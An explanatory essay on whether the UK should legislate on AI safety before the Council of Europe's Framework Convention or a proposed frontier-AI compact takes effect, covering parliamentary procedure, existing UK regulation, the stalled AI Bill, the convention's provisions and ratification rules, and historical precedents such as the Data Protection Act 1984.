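# Whether countries should pass AI safety laws before an international treaty takes effect, and the case for a UK AI Bill

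## The question, and the law the UK has now

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through their own laws, agreements with other states, or both. Many people who want AI regulated would like international rules because a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it almost everywhere else. But treaties are slow because states have to negotiate, sign and ratify them, and often change their own laws to match. AI advances a lot in that time, so each country has to decide whether to pass its own law binding AI developers and users before the international rules are finished.

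The European Union, South Korea, California and New York have passed AI safety laws without waiting for an international treaty, but the United Kingdom has not. Its government said in 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it has yet to introduce any. Ministers now put international agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Two days before that report, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always control AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

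People who argue about whether to wait for a treaty are often arguing about different things. Some doubt that AI needs its own law. Those who think data protection and equality law already cover the harms, if regulators enforce them properly, will oppose an AI statute both before and after a treaty. Others accept the need for a statute but disagree about when to pass it. Early national rules might clash with what other states later agree, or push investment abroad, but a country may negotiate better if it can point to a working law. It also matters which agreement people mean, since the two under discussion have little in common.

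One is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Framework Convention), a treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law that the Council opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The treaty's text is final, and it will bind states that ratify it (formally consent to be bound). The UK has signed, which endorses the treaty but does not yet oblige the UK to carry it out. The EU has ratified, but the latest records do not show the convention in force. The other is the Manchester Compact, an agreement on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) that states have yet to negotiate. The UK hopes to reach it in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. "Waiting for international rules" could therefore mean waiting for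 more governments to ratify the Framework Convention, or waiting for states to agree the text of the Compact.

### From bill to Act

A bill is a draft statute. To become law, it must pass through the same stages in both the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. First reading is a formality without debate. At second reading, members debate the bill's general purpose, and in committee they go through it clause by clause. The whole House can amend it again at report stage, and third reading is the last vote. If the second House changes the text, the bill goes back and forth between the Houses until they agree, a process known as "ping pong". Royal Assent then turns the bill into an Act, although ministers often bring its provisions into force months or years later. A bill that has not passed by the end of the parliamentary session usually lapses.

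A bill's chances depend largely on who introduces it. Ministers introduce government bills, and the government normally has a Commons majority and controls most of the timetable there. Any other MP or peer can introduce a private member's bill, but few of these get enough time to pass without ministers' help. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has tried twice with an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill that would create an AI Authority. The first attempt reached second reading in the Lords in March 2024. The second, in March 2025, went no further than first reading, according to the law firm RPC's *UK AI regulation*. In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, judged it unlikely to become law because the government would not support it. Such bills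 mostly serve to put a detailed proposal to ministers and make them respond.

Each session of Parliament opens with a King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out. It lists the bills the government intends to introduce. The list has political weight but no legal force, so ministers can drop or delay listed bills, or introduce others not on it.

Ministers negotiate and sign treaties, but a treaty does not change the law that UK courts apply until Parliament passes an Act to give effect to it (implementing legislation). A government that waits for a treaty may therefore still need a bill afterwards, unless existing law already does what the treaty requires.

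### The law that already applies

The UK has no statute dedicated to AI. Instead, it regulates AI in the context of its use (House of Commons Library, 2026). In a parliamentary answer in December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that "AI is already regulated in the UK" and listed data protection, competition and equality law, along with the rules of particular sectors (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

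Most of these rules apply when an AI system is used, which ministers call the point of use. Narayan said in a February 2026 answer that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at that point (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An employer that sifts job applications with an AI tool is liable for discriminatory rejections under equality law, just as it would be if a manager had sifted them. Data protection law governs the personal data that goes into the tool, and consumer law applies if a business uses AI to mislead its customers. The company that trained the underlying model also has duties, for example over personal data, but hardly any arise simply from building a powerful model.

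There is a respectable case for regulating AI sector by sector. A tool for drug discovery and a tool for lesson planning go wrong in different ways, and the bodies that know medicines or schools are better placed to say how. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer raised the idea of a single AI regulator for legal services, and the minister replied that it would risk duplicating existing functions and creating uncertainty (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls the approach adaptable but warns that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical expertise to make it work.

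Narayan gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR), a committee of MPs and peers, on 25 February 2026. In the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system before it was deployed under existing law. Narayan gave one example, the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 places on automated decisions, and said that in most other areas the regulator checks compliance after release. Chakrabarti contrasted this with medicines, which need approval before sale. Narayan thought the internet was a closer comparison.

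The minister's clearest example of a check before deployment is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from an Act that loosened an earlier restriction. The 2025 Act revised Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* notes, and the new provisions were in force by February 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The old article broadly barred organisations from leaving decisions with serious effects on a person entirely to a machine. The new version allows more of these decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

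Other limits came up in the same session. The Human Rights Act binds public authorities, so a private company deploying AI is mainly accountable under other laws. People harmed by AI can sue in contract or in tort (the law of civil wrongs), or complain to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Ofcom, the communications regulator, oversees online platforms. When asked whether these routes could cope if AI caused harm on a very large scale, Narayan admitted worrying that offenders would automate faster than regulators.

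Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked whether the government had finished the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee requested in 2023. Narayan had "not seen a single look" of that kind. The government started from known harms and worked back to the law, and had found at least one gap this way. The Online Safety Act covers services that let users interact with each other, search services and pornography sites, so it leaves out a chatbot that does none of these things. Ministers took powers to close that gap in what became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. This method works well enough for harms that people have already noticed and can describe, but it is less suited to new capabilities or to harms that fall between departments. Narayan could not say whether regulators outside the department had done their own search for gaps.

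At least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities related to AI, but none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Four of them coordinate through a voluntary forum. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to take up many discrimination cases, has had a frozen budget for more than a decade, as Holmes (2026) notes in arguing for a cross-sector bill. The JCHR, which went on to call for a rights-based AI Bill, concluded in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated it. Some of these problems come from a shortage of money and staff, which a new statute would not fix by itself. Extra funding, however, would not give regulators a general power to act before an AI system is released, which current law does not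 provide.

Narayan has claimed that copyright law already does what an AI statute would do. At the Labour Party conference in autumn 2026, the minister said that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK, and that there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, called the claim an overstatement. A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without a licence risks a civil claim from the owners but probably not prosecution. The courts have come closest to testing the point in Getty Images' case against the image-generation company Stability AI, but Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. Copyright may make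 it expensive to train a large model in Britain, but it does nothing to make a model safe, and it barely applies to one that a company trained in California and sells to British customers.

### The AI Security Institute

The government's main instrument for frontier models is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a testing body with no legal powers. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it, a change that Narayan attributed to the growing importance of AI for national security. AISI's researchers examine models by agreement with developers, often before release, and share their findings with developers and the rest of government. Leading developers voluntarily committed to testing before deployment at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

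Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports the Commons science committee's finding that, by May 2024, the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models for the tests that were supposed to be central to its work. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. By Narayan's account to the JCHR, access had improved by February 2026. The minister described AISI's access to unreleased models as "unparalleled globally" and saw no reason to change its institutional design, though the question would stay under review. Just before this, Onwurah had pointed out that, according to AISI's December 2025 report, testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

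AISI has good access to models today, but no right to it in future. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the report in which MPs called for frontier AI safety legislation, praises AISI's work but lists what voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last matters most for the argument over a statute, because a developer can release a model even if AISI concludes that it is dangerous.

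Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in the UK, but it cannot make a foreign government allow the model's export. Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. In July 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, said in the evidence session published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in the preceding weeks.

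### The promised bill, 2023 to 2026

The policy of relying on existing regulators dates from March 2023, when Conservative ministers published a white paper, which is a formal statement of government plans. They wanted regulators to apply five principles within their own fields. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by the Commons science committee, lists these as "safety, security and robustness"; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The ministers planned no new law or regulator in the short term, but they left open the option of later requiring regulators by law to have regard to the principles.

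The science committee warned in August 2023 that the UK could fall behind the EU and other jurisdictions, and pressed ministers to say whether they would legislate. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, and senior officials did not accept that AI needed its own legislation. They told the committee that making the technology safer and building up the regulators mattered more, Computer Weekly reported. According to Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024), rumours still persisted that the same government was preparing a law, which lawyers expected to make developers' voluntary commitments compulsory.

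Labour's manifesto for the 2024 general election promised "binding regulation" of the companies that develop the most powerful models. *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* (2024), by the law firm Harbottle & Lewis, links that promise to the new government's first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024. The speech contained more than 35 bills, but on AI ministers undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers, which is easier to postpone than a bill with a name and a date. The official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives a bill's name in brackets after many of the commitments, such as "Employment Rights Bill" after the one on workers' rights, but gives none after the sentence on AI. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the government had stopped short of proposing a specific law, and the technology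 news site UKTN (2024) reported that the wording was not an explicit commitment to a bill.

The government originally planned a short bill aimed at frontier models. Ministers then postponed it in favour of broader legislation, which Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* expected as early as May 2026. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation*, written in mid-2025, says the government also delayed because Donald Trump was back in the White House and it was wary of rules that might soon diverge from American priorities.

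With no date set for the AI bill, peers tried to add AI rules to other legislation. The Lords repeatedly amended the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make AI developers disclose their use of copyrighted works, but the Commons removed the amendments each time. Ministers objected that the bill was not about AI and that the changes could stifle innovation. The Lords gave way on 11 June 2025 in return for a promised government report on copyright and AI.

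By the autumn the consultation was late too. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, thought a draft bill was possible by April or May 2026 if ministers began consulting in late October, according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*. On 29 October a witness told the JCHR, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the consultation had reportedly slipped into the new year. The same witness expected a very narrow bill, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The official reason for the delay, however, was to make the bill broader. By January 2026 ministers no longer gave reasons for the delay. When asked for a timetable, Narayan replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation" ahead of future sessions (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

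The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, included 37 bills, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). When peers asked about AI legislation, ministers cited the Regulation for Growth Bill, which the briefing notes called the Regulating for Growth Bill. It would create powers to run "sandboxes", supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes certain rules so that a company can test a product. Narayan had earlier told the JCHR that human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property were foremost among the possible red lines for such trials. These powers differ from the requirements on developers that Labour had promised two years before.

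Members of both Houses noticed the lack of AI safety legislation. In the Lords debate of 4 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer complained that the government was legislating across sectors on cyber security but had hesitated to do the same on AI safety, which the peer attributed to a fear of impeding growth. On 16 July another asked when AI regulation would arrive, given that AISI could not compel companies to do anything. The minister replied that "we will legislate where we need to" and that rules specific to each context worked best, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Conservatives had taken a similar position in 2023.

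Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister that month. On 20 July Narayan became Minister of State for AI, with the right to attend Cabinet. The promotion raised AI's standing in government but did not revive the bill. In a letter of 23 September to Byrne, Narayan (2026) said only that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Since 2023 ministers had said that regulators needed building up first, that a broader bill would be better than a quick one, and that existing law was enough for most purposes. They had not said in any of these explanations that Britain was waiting for other countries to agree.

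## The Council of Europe's AI convention and what it requires before it is in force

The Framework Convention has been published, so anyone can already read what it would require of the UK. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor, signed it for the UK on 5 September, the day it opened for signature. The treaty has 36 articles (Council of Europe, 2024), and an explanatory report sets out what the drafters meant by them (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty leaves many of its key terms open, and the report is the best guide to the text, though it is not an authoritative interpretation.

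The Council's member states negotiated the convention with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, while 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The negotiators agreed on a "framework" convention, which sets general duties and leaves each party (a state or the EU, once the treaty binds it) to decide how to meet them. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so governments could later add a protocol with tighter rules. The legal scholar Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private companies.

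### What the treaty covers

The treaty applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its definition of AI, taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition excludes simpler software that only follows rules written by people. The treaty's duties apply throughout a system's life, from planning and data collection to retirement.

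The treaty obliges governments to make sure that existing human rights, such as the rights to privacy, a fair hearing and equal treatment, are still protected when an AI system is involved, but it creates no new ones. Lord Vallance, a minister in the technology department, made this point to peers in October 2024 and agreed that the treaty need not mean "new red tape" (Hansard, 2024).

Public authorities and companies acting for them must comply in full. If a local council pays a company to rank housing applicants with an AI tool, the government must make sure the company's work meets the treaty's standards.

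For all other private companies, Article 3(1)(b) lets each party either apply the treaty's main duties (Chapters II to VI) directly or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks those companies create. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway declared on signing that it would apply the duties directly, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU chose to apply the duties directly, through its AI Act. The database lists no declaration from the UK, which can leave the decision until it ratifies.

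A party that chooses other measures must still address the risks from private companies, but under the explanatory report it can do so through administrative or even voluntary measures. The drafters expected these parties' approaches to "develop over time", but set no deadline. In the Lords exchange of October 2024, Lord Browne of Ladyton said that the United States had insisted on giving parties this choice. PACE, the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the advocacy group CAIDP, reported that PACE regretted that the draft did not cover them "to an equal extent" with public bodies.

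Defenders of such a compromise usually argue that a weaker treaty with more members does more good than a strict one with few. The United States signed the convention, but Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* points out that the country may never ratify it, because any American administration faces constitutional hurdles in ratifying treaties. In that case, the other parties will be left with a weaker treaty that does not bind the United States.

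The treaty also excludes national defence altogether. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does cover ordinary policing, unless national security is at stake, and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses.

Research and development is exempt from the convention until a system becomes available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A police trial of facial recognition on a public street would therefore probably be covered, while training a model in a data centre probably would not. The drafters wanted a system's design and development to comply with the convention "in principle" as well, once the developer releases it.

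### What governments have to do

Articles 7 to 13 set out principles on human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. The wording varies in strength. On privacy, each party must have measures "to ensure" that AI systems respect people's rights and personal data. On reliability, it need only take measures "as appropriate". On innovation, the treaty merely calls on parties to enable supervised testing environments, such as the sandboxes in the UK's Regulating for Growth Bill.

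The provisions on remedies are more specific. Suppose an official refuses someone a benefit after relying on an AI system's risk score. If the system could significantly affect human rights, Article 14 requires the government to ensure that someone documents how it works and how officials use it. The claimant must have enough information to contest the decision and a real chance to complain to a competent authority. These requirements cover decisions that AI "substantially informed" as well as those it made alone. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which the drafters thought should include human review, and asks parties to try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Each party decides for itself what counts as a significant effect or a substantially informed decision.

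Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must continue throughout a system's life, include monitoring and documentation, and require testing before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend any use of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights, but the treaty contains no list of banned uses. A government that makes this assessment and decides nothing needs banning has complied.

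Article 26 also requires each party to have at least one body to oversee compliance. The body must act independently and have the powers, expertise and resources to do the job. Governments can set up a new regulator or give the task to existing ones. The explanatory report even allows oversight functions inside government departments, provided they are independent enough of the people they check.

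International supervision is light. A Conference of the Parties can discuss problems and make non-binding recommendations. Each party must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public bodies and private companies. Parties that disagree about what the treaty means must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty creates no court, no fines and no route for individuals to complain to the Conference. People in the UK could still take a case about AI to the European Court of Human Rights, but only under the older European Convention on Human Rights. A government that ratified the Framework Convention and then did very little would mainly risk criticism from other governments.

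### How little it contains on frontier AI

The treaty has no special rules for the most capable models. It does not require developers to give a body like AISI access before release or to report serious incidents, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release. It also exempts research on systems not yet "made available for use". This excludes many of the activities that advocates of frontier rules worry about, since much of a model's training and testing happens before anyone outside the company can use it. The treaty does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether the exemption would still apply if a developer used a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

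Some provisions come closer. Article 25 requires parties to exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks to human rights, including risks that emerge in research. The explanatory report suggests, in its commentary on human review of AI decisions, that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in limits they cannot override. A lawyer could also argue that a model capable of helping someone cause mass deaths threatens the right to life, and that Article 16 therefore already obliges governments to manage the risk.

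That argument is reasonable, but it gives little support for creating a frontier AI regulator. Article 16 leaves each party to choose its own measures, and a government that believed voluntary testing was enough could say so in its report to the Conference. The drafters also confined the treaty to the Council of Europe's field of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and wrote that it was not meant to regulate AI technologies "as such".

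British ministers treated the convention and the promised AI Bill as separate from the start. In October 2024 Earl Russell asked whether the bill would implement the convention. Vallance replied that the bill was "of course a different proposition", according to Hansard, and later said that it would apply only to the few companies at the very forefront of AI. If that is right, the convention is no reason to delay a frontier bill, and ratifying the convention would not remove the need for one.

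### Who has joined, and when it takes effect

By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Fifteen of the signatories are Council of Europe member states, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026), but the UK has not ratified it.

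Some websites wrongly report that the convention took effect in 2025. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) accurately reported the treaty's opening, but an update dated August 2025 stated that the UK, France, Norway and Moldova were among those that had ratified it and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. More than a year later, none of the four had ratified it, and France is not even listed as a signatory.

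Under Article 30, the convention needs ratifications from five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it enters into force on the first day of the following month. The EU counts toward the five but not the three, because it is not a member state of the Council and Article 30 lists it separately from the states that can sign. The convention therefore needs at least four more ratifications, three of them from member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed individually, so as things stand those three would have to come from the 15 member states that have signed.

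Suppose Norway, Iceland and Japan ratify by the end of 2026 and the UK follows on 10 January 2027. With the EU, that would make five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states (Norway, Iceland and the UK). The three-month period would run until 10 April, and the convention would enter into force on 1 May 2027. If Canada ratified on 10 January instead of the UK, there would still be five ratifications but only two from member states, so the three-month period would not start.

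The convention is not yet in force. Under the same rule, it would have needed its fifth ratification by the end of August to take effect by 1 December 2026. More than seven weeks after the end of August, the Dutch Treaty Database still showed only one ratification. The database can lag by a few weeks, but that is too short to explain the gap (it recorded the EU's ratification 19 days after it happened).

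The convention's entry into force would not bind the UK unless the UK had also ratified it. A state that ratifies later must also wait until the first day of the month after three months have passed. This makes it odd for the British government to wait for the convention to take effect before acting on it. The UK is one of the 15 signatories whose ratification would count toward the three still needed, so its own delay could help keep the convention from taking effect.

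### Between signing and ratifying

Signing a treaty has some legal effect even before a state ratifies it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets the general rules for treaties, a state that has signed must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state ratifies or makes clear that it does not intend to join. In 2002, the United States made clear that it would not join the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, which it had already signed.

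This obligation is easy to meet, because it does not require the UK to implement the Framework Convention, pass an AI law or even ratify. A statute that stopped people from challenging any decision made by AI, however badly it affected their rights, might breach it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which Parliament passed after the UK had signed, almost certainly does not. The barrister Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that campaign groups would say the Act had weakened people's protections against automated decisions, but the safeguards it kept are the kind the convention calls for.

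Article 18 also does not stop the UK from going further than the convention before it takes effect. The convention's own Article 22 lets parties give people wider protection than the convention requires. A strict AI Act would be consistent with the UK's signature, whether Parliament passed it before or after ratification.

Ministers must follow the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 to ratify the treaty. They lay it before Parliament with an explanatory memorandum, and can ratify once 21 sitting days have passed without either House voting against ratification. Only days when both Houses sit count, so this usually takes at least a month, and longer if there is a recess. If only the Lords votes against, ministers can go ahead after giving Parliament their reasons. If the Commons votes against, ministers must give their reasons and wait another 21 sitting days, in which the Commons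 can object again. The Commons can in theory block a treaty indefinitely this way, but neither House has to hold a debate or a vote, and ministers' control of the Commons timetable makes it hard to force one.

Parliament cannot amend a treaty during this process. The 2010 Act also gives it no separate vote on a declaration, so ministers could decide how the convention will apply to private companies without MPs voting on that choice.

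Even after ratification, a person refused a benefit could not sue in a British court under Article 14 of the convention unless an Act of Parliament gave them that right. The convention might still affect cases indirectly, because judges presume that Parliament means to respect the UK's international obligations and will usually interpret an ambiguous statute to be consistent with them.

For this reason British governments normally change the law first and ratify afterwards, as they did with the Istanbul Convention on violence against women, which the UK signed in 2012 and ratified in 2022. Otherwise the UK could be in breach of a treaty from the day it took effect. The practice stops ministers from making promises they cannot keep, but it also means that a slow legislative programme can delay ratification for years. If the Framework Convention requires new legislation, waiting to legislate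 until it binds the UK would reverse the usual order.

### Whether the UK could ratify without a new Act

The case for ratifying under existing law starts with the phrase "adopt or maintain", which recurs throughout the treaty. The drafters chose it so that a party could rely on measures it already had, and wrote in the explanatory report that old and new measures "may be equally sufficient". They gave data protection and anti-discrimination law as examples of general laws that could meet the treaty's requirements, and also accepted guidance, administrative measures and court decisions. The UK has all of these, and its policy of leaving AI to existing regulators fits comfortably within a treaty that lets each party use its own system.

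Ministers have relied on this flexibility. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Narayan in February 2026 what stood in the way of ratification, the minister saw "no significant obstacles" to putting the convention into effect, although the work was "pretty extensive". Baroness Lloyd of Effra said in a written answer the next month that the UK already complied with its human rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act (UK Parliament, *Digital Technology*, 2026). According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords on 23 June that states had "broad discretion" over how to implement the convention and could use regulation led by individual sectors.

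Those who think existing law falls short can cite the same explanatory report. Governments may choose their methods, but the drafters described the duty to protect human rights as "an obligation of result", so having a data protection law is not enough if people harmed by AI still cannot get a remedy. Alex Sobel, who now chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, called the UK's legal framework "wholly insufficient" for making private companies respect human rights when they use AI. In evidence to the committee in December 2025, Hooper was inclined to agree and said "we probably do need some amendments to legislation".

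The clearest mismatch between the convention and British law is over people's right to information about decisions involving AI. Article 14 covers decisions that AI substantially informed, even if a person had the last word. Ellen Lefley, a senior lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE, told the same session that British law gives people a right to information only when a decision is fully automated. Lefley gave the example of police using facial recognition to search stored images. They do not have to disclose that they used it in a particular case, so someone under arrest may never find out that it contributed to the evidence. The government requires public bodies to publish records of the algorithms they use, but Hooper, who wanted the requirement put into statute, said they were not doing so properly.

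A government lawyer could respond that Article 14 requires remedies only "to the extent" that a state's existing international obligations do, and that each party can define "substantially informed" for itself. People can also already request their personal data and challenge public bodies in court. This may be enough to defend the UK's position on paper, but it does not help someone who does not know that AI was involved and so has no reason to make a request. Ministers could probably close this gap by amending data protection law, a much smaller change than a general AI Act.

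The UK could name existing regulators as its oversight bodies, but Article 26 requires them to have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. Many are short of money and expertise, which ministers can provide without legislation. But regulators get most of their powers from statute, so Parliament would have to grant any necessary powers they lacked.

Whether the UK needs a new Act depends mainly on its declaration about private companies. If it followed Norway and applied the treaty's duties to them directly, it would need rules on risk management, documentation and complaints for companies across the economy. Current law imposes such rules only in some areas, and guidance is not legally binding, so a new Act, or substantial changes to several existing ones, would be hard to avoid. If the UK chose "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine did, it could cite existing regulators, voluntary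 codes and guidance as those measures. When the JCHR asked how far the convention would extend to the private sector, Narayan replied that this was "still an open question".

The UK could therefore probably ratify with no new AI Act, and perhaps with only minor amendments, if it took the less demanding option on private companies. That would be lawful but hard to reconcile with what the government told the public when it signed. The UK government's *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of artificial intelligence* (2024) said that existing laws and measures "will be enhanced" once the treaty was ratified and in effect in the UK. The peer who asked about ratification in June 2026 quoted this line and asked what steps would follow. The minister's reply about broad discretion gave no steps or date. Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026) records that Lord Clement-Jones,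 a Liberal Democrat, had asked much the same in February.

Campaigners have mostly asked for ratification and new legislation together. The civil society group ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first* urged the UK to ratify promptly and adopt a flexible framework for AI across all sectors. The JCHR wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The convention does not clearly require either, but both would make it much easier to show that the UK was complying.

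The one respectable reason to delay detailed legislation until the convention takes effect is that the Conference of the Parties will then be able to recommend how governments should interpret the treaty's vaguer terms, while a country that legislates now has to guess. But the recommendations will not be binding, and Parliament can amend an Act if a guess turns out badly. Only parties are represented at the Conference, so if the UK waited for its advice before ratifying, it would have no seat while other governments worked out what the treaty meant.

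## What earlier treaties show about going first

Britain passed laws on data protection and human cloning before any treaty on either subject bound it. It also signed a convention on violence against women, then spent ten years changing its law before ratifying the convention. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting gases nine years before the Montreal Protocol. All these laws did something useful at home, but their effects on the treaties varied widely.

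### Data protection: the 1984 Act and Convention 108

The earlier treaty most like the Framework Convention is Convention 108, on computerised personal data, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in January 1981. It too set out principles for a fast-changing technology, left each country to write them into its own law and allowed stricter national rules.

Several countries had legislated before the treaty existed. In October 1980 the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, listed Austria, Denmark, France, West Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden as countries whose data protection laws could allow them to restrict transfers to Britain (Hansard, 1980). Britain had no such law, although official committees under Sir Kenneth Younger and Sir Norman Lindop had reported on the subject in 1972 and 1978. Warren and Dearnley (2005), who drew on unpublished correspondence about the Lindop report,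 concluded that foreign laws eventually pushed a reluctant government to act. By then Britain had lost the lead in data protection policy that the two reports had given it.

The treaty put countries without a data protection law at a commercial disadvantage. Under Article 12 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), a party could not normally block transfers of personal data to another party just to protect privacy. Countries outside the treaty had no such guarantee, and British firms that processed data for foreign customers stood to lose work. "We must not allow any excuse for sanctions against the United Kingdom," Whitelaw told the Commons in April 1983 (Hansard, 1983). Leon Brittan, the next Home Secretary, called ratification the bill's "central target" and said it would gain Britain membership of a "European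 data protection club" (Hansard, *Data Protection Bill*).

The first bill lapsed at the 1983 general election, and its replacement became the Data Protection Act 1984. The Act created a registrar and a public register in which organisations had to declare what personal data they held on computer and why. People gained the right to see computer records about themselves and to claim compensation if inaccurate records harmed them. The registrar could order an organisation to change its practices, and disobeying was a crime.

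Ministers did this although few cases of misuse had been reported. Brittan told MPs that the threat was "still primarily a potential one" and that the important thing was to guard against future abuse. Under Narayan's method for AI, which starts from known harms and works back to the law, the government of 1984 would have had much less reason to act.

Britain's Data Protection Act 1984 did not help bring Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, into force. The convention needed five member states to ratify it, and by June 1985 Sweden, France, Spain, Norway and West Germany had done so. All except Spain had a data protection law before the treaty opened for signature. Britain signed in May 1981 but ratified only in August 1987. Ministers believed that the convention required British law to be in force before ratification, and they were bringing the Act into effect in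 stages.

Spain, by contrast, ratified in January 1984 without a data protection statute. When a peer pointed this out that June, the minister replied that Spain relied on provisions in its constitution (Hansard, 1984). Spain's was one of the five ratifications that brought the convention into effect in October 1985. Britain was the sixth country to ratify, so without Spain the convention would not have taken effect until December 1987. But Spain did not pass a statute until 1992, so Spaniards waited years for rights that people in Britain had gained because Britain legislated first.

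Legislating early had drawbacks. The Confederation of British Industry complained that registration would burden businesses that posed no threat to privacy, and Parliament had to replace the Act in 1998 to comply with a new EU directive. But the new Act kept the rights, and Britain avoided the trade restrictions that ministers had feared.

That commercial motive is mostly missing from the Framework Convention, which has no equivalent of Article 12. Ratifying it does not improve a country's access to other members' markets, so British companies have less reason to press for ratification than they had in the 1980s.

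### Violence against women: ten years from signature to ratification

The Istanbul Convention shows how long the UK can take to ratify a treaty when its trade does not depend on it. The Council of Europe opened the convention for signature in May 2011, and the UK signed in June 2012. The convention took effect for its first members in August 2014, but the UK did not ratify it until July 2022.

Parliament changed much of the relevant law in the meantime. In England and Wales, it made forced marriage a crime in 2014 and controlling or coercive behaviour by a partner or relative a crime in 2015. The main remaining obstacle was Article 44, which requires countries to be able to prosecute their own people for certain offences committed abroad. The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 largely removed that obstacle, and Northern Ireland passed its own law against coercive control the same year.

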